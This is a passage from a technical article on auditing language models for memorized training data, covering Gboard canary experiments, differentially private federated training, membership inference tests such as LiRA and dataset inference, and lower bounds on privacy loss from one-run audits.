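The settings allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Clipping limited each update to a length of 0.8, so after averaging over 20,000 phones, one device could move the model by at most 0.00004 per round. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.000032 in any given direction, which grows to about 0.0014 over 2,000 rounds. If the population was about 4 million phones, as Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate, an average phone took part about ten times and could have moved the model by at most 0.0004 in one direction, well below the noise. A synthetic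 device could have moved it by up to 0.046, about 30 times the noise.

The number of devices holding a canary affected its rank more than the dose did. Canaries on one device with 200 copies had a dose of 230,000 and ranked no better than 270,000th, while canaries on four devices with 14 copies each had a dose of 64,400 and all ranked in the top 762. Clipping is a likely reason, since it limits a device's update to the same maximum length whether the device holds 14 copies or 200. Clipping doesn't explain why canaries with 200 copies tended to rank below those with 14 when they were on one or four devices, but that may be chance, since each setting had only three canaries.

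### Were the single-device canaries memorized?

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe all nine canaries on single devices as far from memorized. But one ranked about 1,600th out of 2 million, an exposure of 10.3 bits, which equals the highest exposure Carlini and colleagues reported for Smart Compose.

A phrase the model had never trained on would rank that high with a probability of 1,600 in 2 million, or 0.08%. The chance that at least one of nine such phrases would do so is

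1 − (1 − 0.0008)⁹ ≈ 0.7%

or about 1 in 140. This calculation singles out the most striking canary after the fact, so it is worth checking all nine together. Their exposures average 3.0 bits, whereas unplanted phrases average 1.44. Nine unplanted phrases would reach an average of 3.0 or more only about once in 190 experiments. The model therefore probably did retain something from a single device.

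Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the canaries with one copy on each of 16 devices far from memorized, but these showed clearer evidence of having affected the model. Their exposures were about 9.1, 4.2 and 4.0 bits. Three unplanted phrases would reach that average in about one in 1,800 experiments.

"Far from memorized" is still a fair description if it means that nobody could recover the words. Three unknown words from a vocabulary of 10,000 have a trillion possible combinations, and a canary with 10.3 bits of exposure would rank roughly 800 millionth among them. But the phrase is a poor guide for an auditor who wants to know whether one device influenced the model at all. The canary's trace in the model also doesn't imply that the model retained phrases from real phones, which took part in training much less often.

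Ramaswamy and colleagues note that they could run the experiment only once, because each run occupied real phones for three weeks. They add that the inflated participation should, if anything, have made memorization more likely, and that a stronger attack, such as one that inspects the parameters directly, might reveal more than the ranks do. They also point out that a keyboard should learn a phrase that enough people use, so memorizing a canary from 16 devices is not necessarily a fault.

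They nevertheless expect such tests to remain necessary as the theory of differential privacy improves. A proof applies to an algorithm under stated assumptions, while a canary test checks the whole system as it runs and can reveal a bug or a broken assumption. However, a test can only reveal bugs that change its results. In the simulation, removing the noise from clipped training on grouped data did not visibly change the number of memorized canaries, so a similar test in production could miss a bug that switched the noise off.

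### From measurements to formal guarantees

Although the 2020 model used clipping and noise, Google could not state an ε for it. The usual proof for DP-FedAvg assumes that the server draws phones uniformly at random from a population of known size. In practice, the server chose among the phones that connected and could only estimate how many existed. If the assumption had held, ε would have been 5.36 for 4 million phones and 9.86 for 2 million. Even then, the guarantee would have applied to each device individually and would have given very little protection to a phrase shared by 16 devices.

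Google later adopted DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), whose privacy proof doesn't need random sampling. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) explain in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* why it also needs less noise. In the simplest case, the model after any round is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far. The noise has to protect these running sums. If the server adds fresh noise every round, the noise accumulates in the sum. DP-FTRL correlates the noise between rounds, so later noise cancels some of the earlier noise.

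One version does this with a binary tree. To calculate the sum of the first seven updates, the server adds a noisy total for rounds 1 to 4, another for rounds 5 and 6, and another for round 7. The result contains three amounts of noise instead of seven. After 1,000 rounds it contains at most about ten. Each update contributes to several totals, so each total needs more noise, but over a long run the sum still contains much less noise than if it were added to every update separately.

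The proof for DP-FTRL requires a maximum number of times each phone takes part and a minimum number of rounds between its turns. A timer on each phone enforces the gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used timers of 48 to 144 hours in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*.

Google launched its first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty, and Google required differential privacy for all future launches of Gboard language models. They report the guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant with a single parameter ρ (rho), where a smaller ρ means a stronger guarantee. Their ρ values range from 0.25 to 1.86, equivalent to ε between 4.49 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The US English model with the strongest guarantee performed about as well as its non-private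 predecessor.

Some of these guarantees are loose. At ε = 4.49, one device's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 89. At ε = 13.69, the limit is nearly 900,000. Actual leakage may be far below these limits, and canaries are one way to investigate it. The guarantees also don't cover adjusting the training settings or choosing which version of a model to launch, and they hold only if Google implements the method correctly.

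The model for Portuguese in Portugal, trained on about 830,000 devices, had the weakest guarantee. The Brazilian model used about 16.6 million devices and had a stronger guarantee, with a ρ of 0.45. A larger population helps because each phone can take part less often. The hypothetical laboratory has far fewer contributors than either model, so it would struggle to protect everything one researcher wrote without losing most of what its model could learn.

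Google has since strengthened the guarantees. McMahan and colleagues report that a better way of correlating the noise reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for one production model, with all other settings unchanged. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which phones upload encrypted text instead of updates. Servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas that the server's operator cannot look into.

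The hardware decrypts uploads only for programs that Google has listed in a public log, so outsiders can check how the training code limits each contribution and adds noise. In a live test, users typed as fast with an English model with a ρ of 0.215 as with the production model, whose comparable value was 0.641. The new model trained in three weeks instead of two months. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, far smaller than a research model. Daly and colleagues note that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

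### Secrets in the updates

A canary test of the finished model measures what someone with access to that model could learn about the training data, but not what someone could learn by observing the training. In the original federated system, each phone sent its update to Google's server, and *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that such an update can reveal what the user typed.

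One attack on Gboard compares the model a phone received with the one it sent back. For each of the 9,502 words in its vocabulary, the model has an adjustable number, called a bias, that makes it more or less likely to predict that word. Training on a sentence moves the biases of the words in it in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction, so the direction of each change shows whether the user typed that word. After one training step on "learning online is not so private", the changes identified exactly those six words.

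To put the recovered words in order, Suliman and Leith used the updated model to generate sentences from them. They kept the sentences whose log-perplexity fell by the largest percentage between the original model and the updated one. They tested this on sets of 16 to 256 short text messages, using a model extracted from the Gboard app. Word recovery was accurate under a wide range of training settings, and many of the reconstructed sentences were close to the originals. The method did not recover words outside the model's vocabulary.

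Suliman and Leith generated these updates themselves and did not intercept any from real users. The attack requires access to an individual phone's update, which Google's server had but ordinary users did not. Differential privacy as Google applied it does nothing to stop the attack, because the server adds the noise after receiving the updates. Adding moderate noise on the phone gave little protection, and enough noise to defeat the attack also ruined the model.

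Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, state that Google's service neither logs individual updates nor gives staff access to them. In June 2023 Google launched a US English model that combined DP-FTRL with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server compute the sum of many updates without seeing any single one. Suliman and Leith had objected that secure aggregation would still require users to trust Google, because Google would run both the server and the system that verifies the phones' keys. The public log and protected hardware of the 2026 system reduce the need for that trust.

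The hypothetical laboratory doesn't use federated learning, but it too may leave copies of the technique in training logs, cached data and other places that a test of the finished model can't check.

### Canaries and sampled passages in model reports

Canaries also appear in reports on large general-purpose models, such as Google's PaLM 2 report, which Schwarzschild and colleagues cite. Another Google team prepared canaries for translation models. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a multilingual dataset, lists 80,400 "generic" canaries that barely resemble natural text. A quarter of them are fully random, and the others share opening passages of 50, 100 or 200 tokens.

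Google's more recent reports have mostly relied on passages sampled from the real training data. *Gemma* (2024) describes a 50-token test of the first Gemma models, like VaultGemma's, that used 10,000 documents from each corpus and looked mainly for exact matches. The results depended on the passages used. With the method of earlier reports, Gemma seemed to memorize much less than the PaLM models, because its training data overlapped little with theirs. A different estimate put Gemma's rate close to PaLM's.

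The definition of a match has also become more important, because a test that counted only exact matches would now miss most of the memorization that recent reports detect. Counting approximate matches raised the total memorization measured in the first Gemma models by about 50%. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate memorization to be about 24 times as common as exact memorization on average, although overall rates were lower than in earlier models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also reports falling rates, with a larger share of approximate matches in some models.

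The reports also cover whether memorized outputs contain personal information. In *Gemma 2* (2024), 0.00026% of memorized data contained lower-severity personal information and none contained the most sensitive kind. The Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 teams found no personal information in the outputs they classified as memorized. The detection software looks for items such as names and numbers, so these results don't show whether a model memorized a method.

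Sampled passages are real training text, but the auditor usually doesn't know how many times the model saw each one. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a rare secret. The test in *VaultGemma* used about a million samples from a training mixture of 13 trillion tokens. Even if each sample were a full 1,024-token sequence, together they would cover about one part in 13,000 of the data. If the laboratory's 40 documents had been scattered through that mixture, one sequence each, the sample would have had roughly a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

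## Membership inference: testing whether a document was in the training data

In a membership test, the auditor takes a document they already have, scores the model's response to it, and labels the document a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. Nobody has to plant anything before training, so the hypothetical laboratory could test its finished research model on each of the 40 documents. The hard part is estimating what score a document would get from a model that had never trained on it.

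### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test labels a document a member if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the laboratory tests two documents, and the research model's loss is 2.82 bits per token on a memo about the secret technique and 1.50 on a standard safety notice. With a threshold of 2.5 bits per token, the test would label the notice a member and the memo a non-member. But almost any model predicts a standard safety notice well, so the low loss is no evidence that the notice was in the training data.

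Calibration compares the model's loss on a document with a second model's loss on the same document. If a reference model trained without either document has a loss of 3.05 on the memo and 1.52 on the notice, the differences are 0.23 and 0.02 bits, so the memo now stands out. Some tests replace the second model with a file compressor, on the reasoning that ordinary, repetitive text also compresses well. But neither a compressor nor a ready-made model is adapted to the laboratory's notation, so part of the difference will come from the notation rather than from the document's presence in the training data.

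A single reference model also can't show how much the loss varies between training runs. A gap of 0.23 bits is strong evidence if runs typically differ by 0.02 bits, and weak evidence if they differ by 0.3. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, addressed this with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA:

1. The auditor trains many reference models on random subsets of the data, chosen so that each document is in half of them.
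2. For the document in question, the auditor collects the losses of the models trained with it and, separately, of those trained without it.
3. The auditor fits a normal distribution to each group, which requires only a mean and a standard deviation.
4. The auditor takes the loss of the model under test and computes how much better the "with" distribution explains it:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the document) / p(loss | trained without it)

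Suppose the models trained without the memo have a mean loss of 3.00 bits per token, those trained with it have a mean of 2.80, and the standard deviation is 0.10 in both groups. The research model's loss of 2.82 is 1.8 standard deviations below the first mean and 0.2 above the second, so

Λ = exp((1.8² − 0.2²) / 2) = e^1.6 ≈ 5

The observed loss is about five times as likely if the memo was in the training data as if it was not. The probability that the memo was in the data also depends on how likely that was before the test. If the laboratory's filter misses one such memo in ten, the test raises the odds from 1:9 to about 5:9, which is still only a little over a one-in-three chance.

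The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that no other test using the same measurement finds more members at the same rate of false alarms, provided that the two distributions are right. This requires the normal curve to fit the measurement. Carlini and colleagues found that it fits the loss of image classifiers badly, so they used log(p / (1 − p)) instead, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The distribution of this quantity is close to normal.

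### Why average accuracy misleads

The true positive rate of a test is the share of members that it labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Changing the threshold to reduce the false positive rate also tends to reduce the true positive rate. In the memo example, a threshold of 2.82 bits has a false positive rate of 3.6% and a true positive rate of 58%. Lowering the threshold to 2.69 bits cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and the true positive rate to 14%.

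Researchers used to report a membership test's average accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues showed how this average can mislead. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tested a loss threshold on those and 25,000 others. The test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The test could rule membership out, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

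Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests. One always gives the right answer for a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reveals anyone's membership. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

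By that measure, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in the image experiment, but it did worse on text. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model for 20 epochs on half of a million sentences from Wikipedia, and used 256 reference models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the member sentences, while a loss threshold found 0.1%, the same as guessing.

LiRA has a version that takes less compute because it trains no models on the document. It estimates only how often a model trained without the document would have a loss as low as the one observed, which for the memo is 3.6% of the time. This version suits an auditor who receives documents after training the reference models, and its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of full LiRA with the same number of models.

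### Large experiments on language models

Most later work on language models avoided LiRA because it takes so much compute, and the tests that took less often did no better than chance. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether those tests were too weak or the task was too hard. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. Most of their tests used 128 reference models, with each text included in the training data of half of them.

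They summarized results mainly by AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Like average accuracy, AUC is a poor measure of performance at low false positive rates.

When Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one epoch on the amount of text that a standard scaling rule recommends for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC, the 489-million-parameter model had the lowest, and the largest model scored 0.553. Using more reference models would not have changed these results much, since doubling them from 256 to 512 in a trial with a 140-million-parameter model raised the AUC by only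 0.2%.

The test was more successful when models trained on the same data repeatedly. A 44-million-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.620 after one epoch on its full dataset, and 0.744 after two epochs on half of it. The AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. Fine-tuning on a laboratory's notes may well involve several epochs, so a membership test could do better there than these one-epoch results suggest.

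Hayes and colleagues also checked how much LiRA's results depend on chance. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half a million texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the batches. The AUC barely changed, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but decisions about individual texts varied much more. At a false positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. For 39.8% of the members, the less common decision occurred in at least about 28% of the runs.

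Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct answer for such a text is not reliable knowledge of its membership, which seems slightly too strong for positive results. At this setting the test labels only about 2% of non-members as members, so a positive result is still evidence of membership even if another seed would have produced a negative one. The instability weakens negative results more, because the test would label many true members as non-members in about half of the runs.

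One study found no correlation between membership scores from the LiRA attack and extraction. For each text, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens and measured the probability it assigned to the next 50. The texts that LiRA identified most confidently were not especially easy to extract, so an auditor can't substitute one test for the other.

### LiRA under realistic conditions

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) examines together further difficulties that an auditor faces in practice. Its experiments used image classifiers and purchase records, with 256 reference models for the auditor. The detailed results may not carry over to language models, but the problems it identifies are general.

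Many earlier experiments attacked models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data. When Jebreel and colleagues used standard techniques to reduce that overconfidence, LiRA became much weaker. Fine-tuning a pretrained model instead of training from scratch weakened LiRA further. The hypothetical laboratory also fine-tunes, which could offset the advantage an auditor would get from repeated epochs.

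Earlier experiments also chose the decision threshold using the target model's scores on known members and non-members. A real auditor doesn't know which documents are members and must set the threshold from the reference models. Jebreel and colleagues found that thresholds set this way didn't produce the intended false positive rate.

Another problem is the usual assumption that half of the candidates are members. The GPT-2 result shows how much this matters. With a true positive rate of 1.4% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of flagged documents that really are members would be:

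| Members among the documents tested | Members among the documents flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |

The laboratory tried to remove all the documents about its technique, so it should expect few of them to be in the training data. A large share of the documents that a membership test flags could therefore be false alarms.

Jebreel and colleagues found that, at very low false positive rates, repeated runs flagged quite different sets of records. Rankings of records by likelihood ratio were more stable than the flagged sets, but a single run still could not reliably identify the few most exposed records.

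### Tests that train no extra models

Training even a few reference models can take too much compute if the model under test is large. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes a test that needs no reference models. It scores the model under test on the record and on many similar records, or neighbours, that the model did not train on, whereas LiRA scores many models on a single record. The test then fits a normal distribution to the neighbours' scores and checks whether the record's own score is unusually high.

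They found neighbours by searching held-out images for those most similar to the record, or by making variations of it with an image generator. The neighbours have to be similar enough to be about as difficult as the record, but if they are too similar, a model that memorized the record will also score them like members. An auditor inside the laboratory can reduce this problem by scoring the neighbours with a copy of the model saved early in training, before it memorized much.

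Rita and colleagues tried this on 500 deliberately mislabelled images and 64 models for each of nine combinations of dataset and training method. Their tests clearly outperformed an earlier method that also needs only one model, and closed much of the gap to tests that use reference models. All the models were image classifiers, so the experiments don't show how well the tests would work on text, where the neighbours might be paraphrases or other documents on the same subject.

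An existing smaller model from the same family can also serve as the reference, which avoids training one. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, did this with the Pythia models and compared the probabilities at every token. For example, a model trained on "Alice's ID is 123 456 789" might give 6 a slightly higher probability than 7 after "123 456", so always picking the most likely token would get the number wrong. If the model's probability exceeds the smaller model's by much more for 7 than for 6, that is a sign that 7 was in the training text. By choosing tokens this way, Chen and Shokri recovered some ten-token passages in which ordinary generation gets one or two tokens wrong. The smaller Pythia models were trained on the same corpus as the larger ones, so the comparison detects only what the larger model memorized more strongly.

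### Near neighbours of members

The similarity problem that Rita and colleagues tried to avoid also affects tests with reference models. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often mislabelled non-members that closely resembled a member. The false positive rate among these non-members was up to several thousand times the rate in the whole dataset. Standard evaluations had missed this because the members that tests identify tend to be unusual, and small datasets contain few other records like them.

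Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor accuses a company of training on private records and cites the test's low false positive rate. The company responds by producing many similar records that it can't have used, and the test labels most of those as members too. They argue that the court should measure false positives on records similar to the disputed one, much as DNA analysts use match probabilities for the relevant population. They conclude that these tests are better at detecting that a model trained on at least one of a small group of similar records than at identifying which one.

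Their experiments used images, but the laboratory's documents are an obvious case of such a group. A positive result for a memo might come from a renamed copy or a later revision. A lawyer who has to prove that one particular file was used would call this a false positive, but the laboratory would want to know about it.

### Benchmarks that measured dates

An evaluation can also go wrong when the non-members differ too much from the members. Many membership tests seemed to work on language models because evaluators took members from before the training cutoff and non-members from after it. *WikiMIA*, a widely used benchmark, did this with Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023.

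*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) re-examined Min-K% Prob, a test that averages the surprise of only the least likely tokens in a text so that predictable phrases don't dominate the score. With the Pythia models, its AUC was close to 0.7 on *WikiMIA* but about 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile, the public corpus on which Pythia was trained. The Pile's creators had split off a validation set at random, so the members and non-members from the Pile came from the same period.

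Maini and colleagues also replaced the member articles in *WikiMIA* with articles from the validation set. The models had trained on neither group, so a real membership test should have scored 0.5, no better than chance. Min-K% Prob again scored 0.7. It was separating older articles from newer ones, which the models predicted less well because subjects and style had changed. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) independently reports the same effect.

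Maini and colleagues found no other test that worked on all 20 parts of the Pile. Replacing words with synonyms and comparing the losses, for example, worked well on philosophy papers but was worse than chance on medical abstracts.

The laboratory could easily repeat the benchmark's mistake by comparing its 40 documents with notes written after fine-tuning. The research model might predict the 40 documents better only because it had trained on other notes from the same months. Notes from the same period about a different project would not be a fair comparison either.

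### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues propose testing a whole collection of documents at once, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Their method, dataset inference, needs a suspect set that the model may have trained on and a validation set of similar documents that it can't have trained on. An author might use published chapters as the suspect set and unpublished drafts as the validation set.

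The auditor splits the suspect set and the validation set in half. Using one half of each, the auditor computes 52 membership scores per document and fits a linear model to learn which scores distinguish the two sets. The auditor then applies the model to the remaining halves and uses a t-test to check whether the average results differ. Fitting the model on separate documents keeps chance patterns in the first halves from producing a false positive in the second.

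Pooling many documents can make a weak membership signal detectable, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose membership shifts a document's score by 0.1 standard deviations, an AUC of only 0.53. With n documents in each set, the difference between the average scores is typically 0.1 × √(n/2) standard errors. For 1,000 documents that is 2.2, which chance alone would exceed about 1.3% of the time. For 40 documents it is 0.45, which chance alone would exceed about a third of the time.

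Maini and colleagues detected Pythia models' training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 texts from each and a p-value threshold of 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the data.) For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was easier with larger models and with duplicated training data. They found no false positives when they compared two halves of the validation data, but zero in 20 comparisons is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

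Pooling the laboratory's 40 documents works well only if most of them were in the training data. If a test had an AUC of 0.7 on single documents, and all 40 were members, the averages would typically differ by 3.3 standard errors. If the filter had missed only four, the difference would shrink to 0.33 standard errors, and the test would almost certainly fail to detect it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only a model's text output, and reports that it can also fail if the developer used fewer than half of the suspect samples.

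*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) also works without probabilities. It fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its outputs on the rest change. The change is larger if the model was already trained on the data.

### Why an ordinary membership test is not proof

Every method described so far needs a false positive rate, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot determine it for a production model. Suppose a writer wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on an article x. The writer has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely otherwise. The relevant rate is

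FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the model trained on the same data without x]

where the probability covers the randomness of training. To estimate it directly, the writer would have to train the model again, many times, without x. But the writer doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and could not afford the runs.

Researchers usually estimate a test's false positive rate for a document x from other documents, by counting how many known non-members the test flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss of either 0 or 1 on x, with equal probability, while its loss on every other unseen document is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will wrongly flag x half the time, but its false positive rate measured on the other documents will be zero.

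Choosing better non-members only partly solves the problem. Some researchers have compared papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after, which largely removes the difference in dates, but this method can only test documents from just before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate, and the developer may have last collected papers from that source a year earlier, in which case none of the supposed members were in the data.

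Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggest as comparison texts, have two weaknesses. A final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, so a model might predict it better without having trained on it. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne", and that a developer then removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign the real text a much lower loss than a copy with the name changed to "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and news about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would need a world in which those texts had been about Leo Osborne instead.

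The laboratory is in a better position than the writer because it has its own data and may be able to repeat the fine-tuning. But the Harry Potter problem applies to it too. Colleagues who read the memo will have used its terms in their own notes, and the research model could have learned those terms from the notes even if the filter removed the memo. Reference models don't remove this difficulty, because LiRA, like counterfactual memorization, may find almost no difference between the two groups if a renamed copy of the memo is still in the data.

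### A rank test with a known false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues propose making part of the document random before anyone trains on it. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit identifier to each article. To test a model, the site would rank the real identifier against the alternatives, as it would to compute an exposure score.

The false positive rate follows from the draw. Take any model that was trained independently of the identifier. Whatever its preferences, at most k of the |R| candidates can have rank k or better, and each candidate was equally likely to become the identifier. Therefore

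Pr[rank ≤ k] ≤ k / |R|

This holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all possible training runs. The writer doesn't need to know the training data or train any reference models.

If the identifier ranks 2,000,000th out of a billion, the p-value is 2,000,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.002. Its exposure is about 9 bits, and 2⁻⁹ is also about 0.002, so an exposure score is a p-value on a logarithmic scale. The next step in a privacy audit is to turn such results into an estimate of ε.

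The same reasoning works with a random sample of decoys. If four of 999 decoys have a lower loss than the real identifier, the identifier ranks fifth out of 1,000, so the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

If the laboratory had put a separate random identifier in each of its 40 documents, there would be about an 18% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.005 by luck. Combining the ranks makes better use of the data. A model that was not trained on the identifiers would rank each one in the better half of its candidates with a probability of one half. If 28 of the 40 ranked in the better half, the p-value would be about 0.008, even if no single rank was unusual.

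The test is valid only if the auditor draws the identifier uniformly and nothing else in the training data depends on the draw. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where crawlers will collect it but people are unlikely to read or quote it. Copying would do less harm to the laboratory's test, because if someone pasted the memo into another file along with its identifier, a low p-value would still show that text from the memo had reached the training data.

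Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark. Software uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones when it generates the text. A model trained on that text picks up some of the preference, which a statistical test can detect even if only 5% of the training text has the watermark. The other is a long passage, extracted from the model, that the model would have been very unlikely to produce by chance.

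The laboratory can't add identifiers to its 40 documents after the fact, but it could have its software put one in every new internal document, so that it could test whether those files later leaked. If a colleague paraphrased a memo in a meeting note, the note would not include the memo's identifier, so the test would miss the paraphrase.

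## From canary detection to a measured privacy loss

A rank test gives the probability that an identifier would score at least this well by chance. Differential privacy guarantees use a different scale, the parameter ε. To compare a model's behaviour with such a guarantee, an auditor plants many canaries, measures how well a test can tell them from similar canaries left out of training, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the result.

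### From detection rates to epsilon

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome of training. Take as the outcome that the test labels a certain canary a member. Its probability is the true positive rate (TPR) if the canary was in the training data and the false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. An (ε, δ) guarantee therefore requires

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

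which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A test that does no better than chance gives ε ≥ 0, which is true of any training procedure. The same argument applied to non-members gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), which is useful when a test is better at ruling membership out than at confirming it.

Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes its research model with a claimed ε of 2 and a δ of 10⁻⁵. An auditor creates 2,000 canaries, plants 1,000 and withholds the rest. The test labels 200 of the planted canaries and 10 of the withheld ones as members, so the TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1%. The point estimate of ε is ln(0.19999 / 0.01), or about 3.0, which contradicts the claimed value of 2.

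The counts could be partly luck, so the auditor replaces each rate with a confidence limit. With exact binomial limits, the TPR is at least 17.6% and the FPR is at most 1.83%. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence, and

ε ≥ ln(0.176 / 0.0183) ≈ 2.3

The claimed ε of 2 still fails, but a claim of 2.5 would have survived.

Most of the drop from 3.0 to 2.3 comes from the FPR, which depends on only ten canaries. If the test had flagged no withheld canaries, the point estimate would have been infinite, but the auditor could have said only that the FPR was below about 0.37%. Even a test that classified all 2,000 canaries correctly would show only that ε is at least 5.6. The auditor also has to fix the threshold in advance, because reporting the best of many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely.

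### Auditing with one training run

The confidence limits above treat the 2,000 canaries as independent trials. To make them truly independent, the auditor would have to train a separate model for each one. Planting all the canaries in one model is far cheaper, but they can affect one another's scores. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that an auditor can still get a valid bound this way:

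1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores every canary, for instance by how far its loss fell during training.
4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the others.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

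The conversion uses Bayes' rule. Before training, the odds that a given canary is included are 1 to 1. If δ is zero, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is correct with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This limit is 75% when ε is about 1.1, and 98.2% when ε is 4. It holds even if the auditor already knows which of the other canaries were included, because the coin flips were independent. The auditor is therefore no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than a coin with that bias is to land heads that many times in the same number of tries. If the auditor makes more correct guesses than the coin would plausibly give heads, the true ε must be larger than the one assumed. A small δ adds a correction.

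In the laboratory's case, the auditor might flip a coin to decide whether to include each of 2,000 canaries, guess that the 210 with the highest scores were included, and be correct for 200 of them. The odds of a correct guess are 20 to 1, which again gives a point estimate of 3.0 for ε. With 95% confidence, ε is at least about 2.4.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 5,000 artificial canaries, each of which affected a different single parameter. The auditor had "white-box" access, meaning that it could see every intermediate version of the model. For models with a proved ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit established lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. Auditing the model with a proved ε of 8 reduced its accuracy from 78% to 76%.

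### What a single run misses

An audit is valid if its lower bound rarely exceeds the true ε, and tight if the bound approaches the true ε as the number of canaries grows. The one-run audit is valid but often not tight. In an idealized example, Steinke and colleagues simulated a procedure that publishes a noisy score for each of 100,000 canaries. Its true ε was 4.38 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The best audit made 1,510 guesses, got 1,439 right, and gave a lower bound of only 2.675. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also reports that the method isn't tight for this kind of noise, whatever settings the auditor chooses.

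Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, traced the shortfall to three causes and illustrated each with a simple algorithm that offers no differential privacy at all:

- One algorithm publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, so most guesses are no better than chance.
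- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably reveal nothing.
- The third collects a yes or no from each person and publishes only whether the number of yeses is odd. Someone who knows every answer but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing useful.

They call the third problem interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD, the standard training method that clips each record's effect and adds noise. The first problem also matters to the laboratory, because an audit based on thousands of canaries could give a low ε even if the laboratory's model leaked a few unusual documents completely and protected everything else.

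### Mu, a measure on a normal scale

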